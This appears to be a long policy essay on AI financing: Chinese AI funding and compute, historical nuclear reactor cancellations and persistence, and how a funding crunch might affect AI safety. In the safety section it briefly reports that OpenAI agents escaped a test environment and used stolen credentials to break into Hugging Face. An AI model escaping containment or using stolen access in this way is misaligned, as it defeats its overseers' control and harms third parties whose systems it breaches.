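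Venture capital matters far less to AI in China than in the United States. CICC, a state-backed investment bank, estimates that venture investors put $175 billion into American AI in 2025 and $6 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

State funding for AI is hard to count because official totals cover much more than AI. The table uses figures from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, converted at 2025 exchange rates.

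| Source of money | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology and telecom companies | 490 billion yuan ($68 billion) in 2025 | AI, including spending by three state-owned telecom operators |
| Government science budget | 1.24 trillion yuan ($172 billion) in 2025 | All science and technology |
| Bank loans to small technology companies | 3.27 trillion yuan ($450 billion) at the end of 2024 | All technology |
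| State-guided venture fund | Target of nearly 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | Advanced technology, with private money included |

Local governments also provide subsidies. Beijing has encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. State-owned enterprises and large technology firms lead these projects.

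State-owned banks may matter most in a crunch, because the government can press them to lend to favored industries when private lenders pull back. Loans to small technology companies grew 21 percent in 2024, 14 percentage points faster than other loans. But the state can also cut back. According to Asia Times, Beijing scaled back an earlier data-center boom because of a slowing economy and overcapacity.

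A lab can take state money without becoming a state body. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund. When it took outside investment in mid-2026, the national AI fund received about 0.28 percent of the company, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A partnership of other investors received about 8.5 percent. Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, has the largest share of that partnership, followed by the battery maker CATL.

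### What Tencent and Alibaba can afford

Tencent and Alibaba both spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Tencent's capex was 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion), more than five times that of a year earlier, and its free cash flow was -69.1 billion yuan, according to Now財經's *【騰訊AI燒錢】第3季資本開支飆逾5倍 自由現金流負691億人民幣*.

Tencent's free cash flow was negative mainly because it made large advance payments for computing, which reduced its operating cash flow to 2.6 billion yuan (钛媒体, *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元*, 2026). Without those payments, free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan. Tencent executive James Mitchell expects advance payments to fall now that the company has long-term contracts, but says cash capex will stay near its peak through 2027 (Yicai Global, *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026).

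Alibaba is in a weaker position. In *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 饶 (2026) puts its quarterly capex at 50.5 billion yuan and its free cash flow at -34.5 billion. Alibaba would have had to cut capex by about 68 percent to fund it from operating cash flow, a deeper cut than even Oracle needed. The HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of shares it sold in August would cover two quarters of that shortfall. Chief executive Eddie Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to be positive after that.

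Chinese companies therefore need savings or outside money too. Moody's notes that they have lower share valuations and less access to bond investors than American companies. Their large cash balances help. Alibaba might have to slow down in a crunch, but it could cut its capex by far more than half and still pay for training runs.

### The Horinger data center

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centers in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the data center has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

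Epoch AI started with satellite images. The type, size and number of a building's cooling units indicate how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four were running, based on water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fans.

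They then inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips the buildings probably held, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has roughly 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 is also a poor measure of China's total computing, which is spread over many sites and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

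### More money than chips

Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Tencent's capex in one quarter would pay for almost two such sites. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing, $140 billion, the low end of Moody's forecast, would buy the equivalent of nearly 1.8 million H100s in a year. The 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 add up to about 690,000. Much of the $140 billion will go to other equipment, but Chinese companies could still pay for more Huawei chips than they can get.

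Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough to meet demand in China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. US, Japanese and Dutch export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

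Alibaba's plans show the same limit. In November Wu said the company might lower its long-term computing targets and total investment because of changing government policy on computing, including new export controls. Alibaba is counting on its own chip division to supply more chips from 2027.

A chip shortage partly protects Chinese AI from a capital crunch. Suppose Chinese companies want $30 billion of Huawei's chips in a year and Huawei can make only $20 billion worth. If a crunch cut their budgets by a third, Huawei would still sell every chip. Expanding chip production also takes money, but much of that comes from the state. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors started China's third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion at the time).

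### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek started with a small allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, according to a leaked talk to investors discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

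DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's output. The chips will be used to run models rather than train them (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). On December 1, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

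DeepSeek says Ascend chips already serve large numbers of its users, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). It calculates that each chip brings in about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices. Real income is probably lower because few chips are busy all the time, but even a small fraction of that amount would pay for electricity and upkeep, so DeepSeek could keep its service running without new investors.

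Training a frontier model on Chinese chips is harder, and there is less evidence that it can be done. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips, but a model that large is not necessarily at the frontier.

### Could an American crash help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that after a crash, Chinese AI companies could win customers in developing countries whom American companies no longer served. American companies would lay off staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies would be better protected because their money comes from both state and private sources, and their models are cheaper and often free to download. Customers who moved to Chinese models would then find it expensive to switch back.

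Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models had reached a plateau, but they have improved rapidly since. The rest of its argument does not depend on that premise, because a crash could also start with debt or share prices. The argument's main weakness is that it concerns who sells AI rather than who develops the most advanced models. Cheap models may win many users without earning enough to train better ones. BOFIT describes the Chinese industry's profits as weak because companies that give models away must earn their money later from cloud and support services.

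A crash would also hurt Chinese companies through the stock market. Chinese technology shares fell sharply on November 19, the day after Tencent's results. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) puts Tencent and Alibaba's lost market value at 5 trillion, which is at least $640 billion whether the figure is in yuan or Hong Kong dollars. Wu described Alibaba's spending plans for 2027 and 2028 on the evening of November 19, so the fall had not yet changed them.

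Smaller labs are more exposed to a capital crunch. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both lose money, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. By April their share prices had multiplied but could move more than 10 percent in a day, according to Fortune (2026). If they could no longer raise money by selling shares, Zhipu might turn to the city governments whose funds invested in it in 2025, and other labs could sell themselves to Tencent or Alibaba.

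An American recession could do broader harm by reducing demand for Chinese exports, and with it company profits and tax revenue. When China's exports fell 16 percent in 2009, the government responded with a 4 trillion yuan stimulus program, and new bank lending roughly doubled. Local governments have much more debt now, so Beijing may be less willing to repeat that. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which have gained from this year's high prices, would earn less in a crash, but Chinese data centers would benefit from cheaper memory. Alibaba named component prices among the reasons its capital spending rose.

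Chinese labs would also have fewer leading models to learn from. They can study American research and products, and train their own models on American models' answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this, but outsiders do not know how much it contributed. If American progress stopped, Chinese labs might catch up in about seven months using methods American labs had already developed. After that they would have to find the next improvements themselves, with much less computing power.

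American export policy could outweigh all of these effects. If American customers canceled orders, Nvidia would want to sell more chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article defending export controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chatham House instead expects Washington to tighten controls to protect its lead. China could gain a great deal from a crash, but only if the United States let it buy the surplus chips.

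### Rivalry as a reason to keep spending

The best evidence that Chinese work would continue is that its funders have committed to it for at least another year. Tencent and Alibaba have published spending plans, DeepSeek is building its cluster, and Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A long crunch has not yet tested any of this. Chinese labs could probably keep advancing frontier AI, but well below the pace of the American boom, because Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's.

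China's AI progress already affects American politics. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it had trained cheaply. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American AI policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt within a week. When OpenAI requested wider tax credits that October, it warned that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51.

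A crash would strengthen that argument. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) identifies America's much larger stock of AI chips as its real advantage. If private investors stopped adding to that stock, officials could present public money as the only way to keep the lead. The Horinger estimate also supports the opposite case, because a country with so much more computing power could tolerate a slower build-out for a year or two, though a seven-month lead in models leaves less room for delay.

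One can accept the rivalry argument without supporting a bailout. Export controls slow Chinese labs at little direct cost to the Treasury. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and China as ahead in energy. It recommends that allied countries pool their demand and production. That would direct public money toward factories and supply chains, and a lab like OpenAI could still fail.

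## Private reactor orders that stopped and state reactors that continued

Rivalry with China could lead governments to keep funding AI after private investors give up on it. Program persistence is the tendency of a project to keep its funding after its original economic case has weakened, and some of the best-documented cases are in nuclear power. American electric utilities canceled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, while Japan and France kept funding troubled experimental reactors for years. This contrast suggests that states are more likely than private owners to continue such projects, but ownership is only part of the explanation because several public owners also stopped.

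### A hundred canceled reactors

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 251 reactors that US utilities had ordered since 1953. By the end of 1982 they had canceled 100 of these, or 45 percent of the total capacity ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
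| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

Utilities had expected electricity use to keep growing by 7.1 percent a year, as it had from 1960 to 1972. The oil crisis of 1973 raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and growth in electricity use fell to 2.6 percent a year, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. At that rate, demand would take 27 years to double instead of ten. By 1982 the country had about a third more generating capacity than it needed at peak times.

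Reactors due for completion in the 1980s also cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, after adjusting for inflation. The cost of coal plants roughly tripled, and they took far less time to build than reactors.

Borrowing costs rose just as utilities needed more money. New A-rated utility bonds paid 4.7 percent interest in 1965 and 13.4 percent in 1980, according to the Energy Information Administration. Over the same period, the amount private utilities had to raise from outside investors grew from $1.8 billion to $21.9 billion a year. Their shares fell from 2.3 times the accounting value of their assets to 0.7 times, so selling new shares hurt existing shareholders.

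Suppose a utility needed another $2 billion to finish a reactor that would replace oil-fired power and save $210 million a year in fuel. At 4.7 percent, interest on the $2 billion would be $94 million a year, less than the savings, so the reactor would be worth finishing. At 13.4 percent, interest would be $268 million, more than the savings. If only $1 billion of work remained, interest at the higher rate would be $134 million, and the reactor would again be worth finishing. This example leaves out repayment of the loan and changes in the price of oil, but it shows why utilities finished some half-built reactors and abandoned others.

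The US kept adding reactors for about a decade after utilities had stopped ordering them. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* counts 47 reactors, all approved before 1977, that started up in the late 1970s and the 1980s and more than doubled US nuclear capacity.

Construction progress was a poor predictor of whether a reactor would be finished. In mid-1982 the Energy Information Administration identified 18 unfinished reactors as at risk. Utilities eventually completed three of them, Vogtle 2 (11 percent complete in mid-1982), South Texas 2 (18 percent) and Limerick 2 (30 percent). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* includes Hartsville A1 in Tennessee, which had been 44 percent complete. Zimmer, in Ohio, was almost finished when its owner canceled it in 1984 and converted it to burn coal.

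Hartsville belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government. TVA was not short of capital, but it canceled eight reactors between 1982 and 1984 because its demand forecasts had fallen too far to justify finishing them. In Washington State, a public agency stopped building two reactors in 1982 because it could not sell enough bonds, then defaulted on $2.2 billion of debt, as Power Magazine recounts. It also suspended a third reactor that was 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Both owners were public, but they depended on selling electricity, so weak demand could stop them too.

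### Monju's 250 days

A breeder reactor turns the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it uses. Governments wanted breeders after the Second World War because they expected uranium to run short. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and breeders were expensive and hard to run, partly because most use liquid sodium coolant, which burns in air. Only governments have paid for large breeders since Fermi 1, a private American reactor that partially melted down in 1966 (Sokolski 2019, *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*).

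Japan had few energy resources of its own and chose in the 1960s to develop a breeder reactor, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (2019), which operated the Monju breeder. The government approved Monju in 1983, and construction began in 1985. The reactor first sent power to the grid in August 1995. Four months later, sodium leaked and caught fire, and the operator made the scandal worse by hiding video of the damage.

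Monju did not run again until May 2010. Three months after the restart, a 3.3-ton machine for moving fuel fell into the reactor vessel. Regulators then found that the agency had skipped thousands of equipment inspections, and barred it from preparing another restart. In November 2015 they called for a new operator, but no Japanese utility would take over the reactor, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Future of Japan's Monju plutonium breeder reactor under review* (2016).

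Japan's government decided to close Monju in December 2016. The country's Board of Audit found that the reactor had cost at least ¥1.13 trillion ($10.3 billion), run for 250 days and achieved 16 percent of its intended results, The Japan Times (2018) reported. Monju ran for 205 of those days before the sodium leak, according to Enerdata's *The Japanese government approved Monju's decommissioning plan*, which leaves 45 days in the 21 years between the leak and the decision to close it.

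The government kept Monju while delay was cheap compared with the alternatives, and gave up on it only when keeping it required a large new payment. Maintaining the reactor cost ¥20 billion a year, according to Fox News' *Japan decides to scrap Monju fast breeder nuclear reactor*. Dismantling it will cost at least ¥375 billion over 30 years, or about ¥12.5 billion a year, so closing it would at first have saved only ¥7.5 billion a year. But Japan adopted stricter safety rules after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and officials estimated that another restart would cost more than ¥540 billion.

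Even then, Japan kept its goal of developing a fast reactor. Takubo (2017) reports that ministers said this policy "has not changed at all" and that they planned to join the French ASTRID project. France dropped ASTRID in 2019. In 2023 Japan chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to lead the design of another fast reactor.

France's own large breeder, Superphénix, had a similar history. It joined the grid in 1986, leaked sodium the next year and spent much of the following decade shut down for repairs or legal reasons. In 1996 the French Court of Auditors put its cost at about 60 billion francs, or more than $10 billion. It produced less than a tenth of the electricity it would have made running constantly at full power. Its economic case had collapsed long before, but the project ended only after a change of government. The new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, needed the Green party's support and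 announced the closure in 1997, just after one of the reactor's best years.

### Why governments kept paying

Taxpayers barely notice the cost of a project like Monju. Its upkeep cost about ¥160 (less than $1.50) a year per person in Japan, so hardly anyone had a reason to campaign against it.

But spreading losses widely can also make a project easier to stop. When an American utility canceled a reactor, regulators often let it recover its costs from customers over ten years, and it could deduct the loss from its taxes. The Energy Information Administration estimates that customers and taxpayers bore around 70 percent of the loss, which made canceling easier for investors to accept. Utility managers also had to borrow at 13 percent to continue a project, whereas Monju's managers received a budget.

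The benefits go to a few agencies, companies and regions, which fight for them. By the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had finished its main job, enriching uranium, and needed a new project large enough to justify its budget. Sokolski, who later worked in Washington to end the American breeder project, says many House members received public works for their districts in return for supporting it. According to a trade newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1983), the Energy Department offered to set aside $100 million of the work for minority-owned firms while supporters sought votes in the House.

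A state project also has no share price. Investors could see a utility's troubles while its reactor was still under construction, and they charged it more to raise money. Monju had no shares to sell, and the Board of Audit reported its figure of 16 percent 17 months after the government had decided to close the reactor.

Japan wanted a breeder reactor for energy security, and losing money does not prove that goal mistaken. Uranium is cheap today but could run short in 50 years, and Sokolski says breeder supporters have repeatedly moved the date of the expected shortage. Auditors can also be unable to judge a project by its finances alone. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982), by Congress's auditing agency, criticized the American project's revenue forecasts but added that costs and revenues should not dominate the decision, because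 this was a research project.

Finally, officials who close a project have to admit that it failed and pay for closing it. Japan owned about 47 tons of separated plutonium in 2016. The plan to use it in breeders had helped justify the country's costly program for reprocessing spent fuel, so closing the Monju breeder raised awkward questions about that program too. Waiting can also make closure more expensive. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) reported that the estimated cost of ending the American project rose from $152–350 million in 1979 to $248–422 million in 1981.

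### How Congress ended Clinch River

The American project, a breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee, had all the same protections as Monju, but Congress ended it before the reactor was built.

President Richard Nixon backed the project in 1971, when it was expected to cost about $400 million. Electric utilities later promised $257 million. The cost estimate kept rising, but the utilities' pledge stayed the same apart from interest.

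| Year of estimate | Expected total cost | Utilities' original pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | 64% |
| 1972 | $699 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 15% |
| 1983 | Over $4 billion | 6% |

President Jimmy Carter tried from 1977 to end the Clinch River breeder reactor project, partly because he feared that trade in plutonium would help more countries build nuclear weapons, but Congress kept funding it. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, published by The American Presidency Project, Carter complained of having to spend $15 million a month on a project that was "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary". President Ronald Reagan then supported it. In December 1982 the project survived in the Senate by one vote, and Congress told the Energy Department to look for more private money.

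The department returned with a plan to raise $825 million from new investors and lenders. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) found that these backers would take "virtually no risks", because the government would guarantee their money and pay for any cost overruns. Private investors were willing to take a larger share of the project only on those terms. Shareholders would earn about 37 percent a year after tax. The plan would cost the government almost $250 million more, in present value, than funding the reactor directly.

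Supporters also asked for $1.5 billion at once, which would have replaced the yearly votes on the project. On October 26, 1983, the Senate rejected the money 56 to 40. Sokolski says the deciding votes came from 16 former supporters. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had turned against the project and given conservatives who favored nuclear power a reason to oppose it. A video of an Energy Department test had also shown concrete exploding when it touched liquid sodium, and some supporters changed sides after hearing about the video.

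Clinch River was easier to stop than Monju because it existed mostly as plans, components and a cleared site. It still needed $2.5 billion, and its opponents could try again to stop it at each yearly vote. They could also promise to keep the government's separate breeder research program, much as Japan later kept its fast-reactor policy, so senators could reject the reactor without giving up on the technology.

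The US government has abandoned other large technology projects besides Clinch River. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) covers six large federal technology projects. Cohen said in an interview with Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only one, a communications satellite program, had been worth its cost. Congress ended the supersonic airliner in 1971 and the main synthetic-fuel program in the mid-1980s. The space shuttle, another of the six, flew until 2011 even though it had failed to become the cheap commercial launcher its backers had promised.

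### What would carry over to AI

Investors bear most of the losses on frontier AI today, and they can refuse to put in more. A government program would spread its losses much more widely. The $25 billion program estimated earlier would cost each American a little over $70 a year, about 50 times what Monju's upkeep cost each Japanese person. People might notice that, but it would be a small part of the federal budget.

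The regional lobby for AI would probably be weaker than the one for reactors. A data center needs thousands of construction workers but few permanent staff, and many voters oppose having one nearby. Agencies and suppliers would have stronger reasons to defend a program. A government laboratory that had planned around a huge computing budget would be in much the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, and chipmakers would want to keep their orders.

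Share prices now show daily how investors value Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, though founder control could let Meta persist with its spending even if its share price fell. A government lab would have no share price, but outsiders could compare its models with Google's on the same tasks. The Monju reactor had no competitor in Japan that could have exposed its poor performance in this way. Most such comparisons would be impossible if the government lab were military and secret.

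Of the reasons states kept building reactors, security applies best to AI. US officials can ask for money to protect the country's lead while Chinese models are behind, or to regain it if those models catch up, so no result from the race would clearly show that the spending was a mistake. The narrower claim that the military needs its own lab is easier to test, because a government lab would be hard to defend if the Pentagon could buy a better model from Google for less.

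Admitting failure would be embarrassing with AI too, but closing a data center would be cheaper than closing a reactor, because it leaves no plutonium or radioactive sodium behind and its owner can sell the chips and reuse the building. The main cost would come from contracts. A government that had promised to buy computing for ten years would have to keep paying or negotiate its way out, as the US government would have had to do with Clinch River's contractors.

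### An AI program cannot lie idle

A reactor costs most at the start, and its owner can then keep it for decades with modest spending. Monju's yearly upkeep was less than 2 percent of what Japan had spent on it. An AI program needs far more spending each year because its chips wear out and become outdated.

The one-gigawatt government site in the earlier example cost $55 billion to build, and about two-thirds of that, or $37 billion, went to computing equipment. Replacing that equipment every five years would cost about $7.5 billion a year. Staff would add $6 billion a year and electricity $1 billion, bringing the total to $14.5 billion a year, more than a quarter of the original construction cost.

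Japan's Monju reactor sat idle for more than 14 years and then restarted with largely the same equipment. An AI site could not wait that long and resume frontier training with its original chips. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, it buys more than 100 times as much after 14 years.

The need for new money gives opponents regular chances to stop the program. The Monju and Clinch River reactor projects both ended when their supporters needed a large new payment, and a frontier AI program would need such payments repeatedly. This is less of an obstacle for a government than for a company, though, since $14.5 billion a year is about 1.5 percent of the US defense budget.

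AI also has paying customers, which no breeder reactor had on any scale. Their money can keep existing models running, much as electricity customers kept paying for finished reactors after utilities stopped ordering new ones. The models' owner decides whether to spend any of that money on new models.

Having several owners does not guarantee that the work will continue. Dozens of American utilities ordered reactors, and all of them stopped ordering because the same slowdown in electricity demand hit them. Each utility had a local monopoly, so it could cancel a reactor without losing customers to a rival. But an AI lab that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to one that continued.

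The American cancellations are also a weak guide to what a capital crunch would do by itself. Utilities cited slower demand for 52 of the 100 cancellations and financial trouble for 44, often citing both. They blamed a shortage of capital alone for only five. Reactors were also getting more expensive, while AI of a given ability is quickly getting cheaper. Labs would be in a better position than the utilities were if investors withdrew while customers still wanted more AI, but the comparison would fit much better if demand for AI fell as well.

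Persistence usually delays a project's end rather than preventing it. Six years passed between Carter's first attempt to stop Clinch River and the Senate's final vote. Superphénix lasted ten years after its first sodium leak, and Monju lasted 21. Even six years would be a long time in AI. By the earlier estimate for a frozen budget, METR's time horizon would double every 28 months, so after six years AI could complete tasks about six times as long.

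That calculation holds only if the money still produces progress, and the breeder reactors show it may not. Japan kept paying for Monju and got 45 more days of operation. A government AI lab protected from competition could likewise keep its budget while its best researchers left and its models fell behind.

### The AI arrangement most like a breeder

| Arrangement | Who could stop the money | When they could do it |
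|---|---|---|
| Independent lab, such as Anthropic | Customers, lenders and buyers of new shares | At any time, once its savings run out |
| Founder-controlled company, such as Meta | The founder, under some market pressure | Whenever the company sets its budget |
| Lab with a ten-year government purchase contract | Officials and Congress | At renewal, or earlier at a price |
| Government lab with a public budget | Congress and the president | Every year |
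| Secret military lab | The president and a few congressional committees | Every year, with little outside evidence |

A secret military AI lab would most resemble a breeder reactor program. It would have no customers or share price, outsiders could not compare its models with others, and its purpose would be national security. Its staff and contractors would have a strong interest in keeping it going, and most of the people paying for it would not know what it had achieved. It would still need new chips, but officials could include their cost in a defense budget that Congress has to pass anyway.

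A private lab could come close to being protected from cancellation if the government guaranteed its debts or promised to buy its computing for many years. Its shareholders would then have less reason to stop a failing project, just as Clinch River's investors would have had under the 1983 plan. Congress could look for the same warning sign by asking how much private investors would put in without a guarantee. In late 2026 they were still willing to invest tens of billions of dollars in frontier labs without one. If they stopped, and the government took over the risk while Congress gave up its yearly vote on funding, an AI program would have the protection that Clinch River's supporters failed to get.

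## What a change of funder would do to safety

A secret military lab would be the hardest kind to stop, but not necessarily the most dangerous. People can misuse powerful AI models, for example to break into computer networks or design weapons. Models can also act against their operators' intentions. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

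A capital crunch would give governments and researchers more time to deal with both risks. It would also strain labs' finances, which might make them less careful.

### More time, but perhaps less safety work

Lawmakers gain a lot from a delay, because writing a law takes years however much money they have. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Suppose a US law takes two years to pass and take effect. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time. If a crunch stretches the doubling time to eight months, they will grow eightfold, and the finished law is more likely to fit the models it covers.

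Safety research needs money as well as time. The table shows a hypothetical lab that is two years away from a dangerous capability. In a crunch, the lab has half the research budget and takes four years to reach it.

| | Yearly research budget | Safety's share | Years to the dangerous ability | Total spent on safety by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $10 billion | 5% | 2 | $1 billion |
| Crunch, same share for safety | $5 billion | 5% | 4 | $1 billion |
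| Crunch, safety cut first | $5 billion | 2% | 4 | $400 million |

If safety keeps its share of the budget, the lab does the same amount of safety work before reaching a given level of capability, but over more years. The extra time still helps when one experiment has to wait for the results of another. If managers cut safety first, the lab reaches that level having done less than half as much safety work.

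Researchers outside the labs could lose funding too. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, a large new source of money for AI safety, closed almost at once. The essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a crash many funders would move on and bright young people would avoid the field. It describes the extra time as the biggest benefit of a crash.

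### Would labs cut safety first?

Some companies have cut similar work when they needed to save money. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, partly with about $13 billion of debt, and within days laid off half the staff, including nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team. In early 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, while it was investing billions in OpenAI. It kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Both teams worked mainly on problems such as bias in existing products, so these cuts are an imperfect guide to what would happen to research on catastrophic risks.

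OpenAI has broken up such research teams even when it had plenty of money. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, and it dissolved the team ten months later after both leaders left. The *Financial Times* reported that in late July 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says the people in charge of each risk all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and in both accounts separate leaders handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

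In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but Chan reports that all three feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety. After a crunch, fewer labs would be hiring, so speaking up would be a bigger risk to a researcher's career.

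Labs would keep some safety work because their customers need it. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents and that insurance may not cover the resulting liabilities. These risks give labs commercial reasons to make agents follow instructions. Labs could more easily cut research on dangers that no customer has faced yet.

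### Money, rivals and the pressure to release

A lab that is short of cash can less easily afford to delay a release for safety testing. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month and the safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost the lab $1.5 billion in revenue. That is about 2 percent of the $80 billion that OpenAI may have at the start of 2027, but half the cash of a lab with $3 billion.

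*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after GPT-6 Astra received a "Critical" cybersecurity rating under the company's own rules. Some business customers lost access mid-task without warning. OpenAI could afford to be this cautious, but a lab that depended on next month's payments might hesitate to do the same.

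A rich owner could afford to delay a release, but may not if a rival is close behind. Google demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it might say false or offensive things. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own public chatbot about two months later. Google had a large advertising income throughout, so competition explains the change better than a shortage of money does.

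Anthropic has openly acknowledged the same pressure. Voss writes that the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, in February 2026 because of competition. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will embed outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

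Fewer competitors could make restraint easier, because an agreement among three labs requires trust between only three pairs of rivals, compared with 15 pairs among six labs. But the surviving labs could be stronger than before. One reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects a company such as Google to have its "pick of the wreckage", including both researchers and nearly finished data-center sites.

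Losing independent labs would also remove a check on other labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models and published the results. If both became divisions of large technology companies, dissatisfied researchers would have fewer places to go, and the new owners might not allow such tests.

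### What military funding would hide

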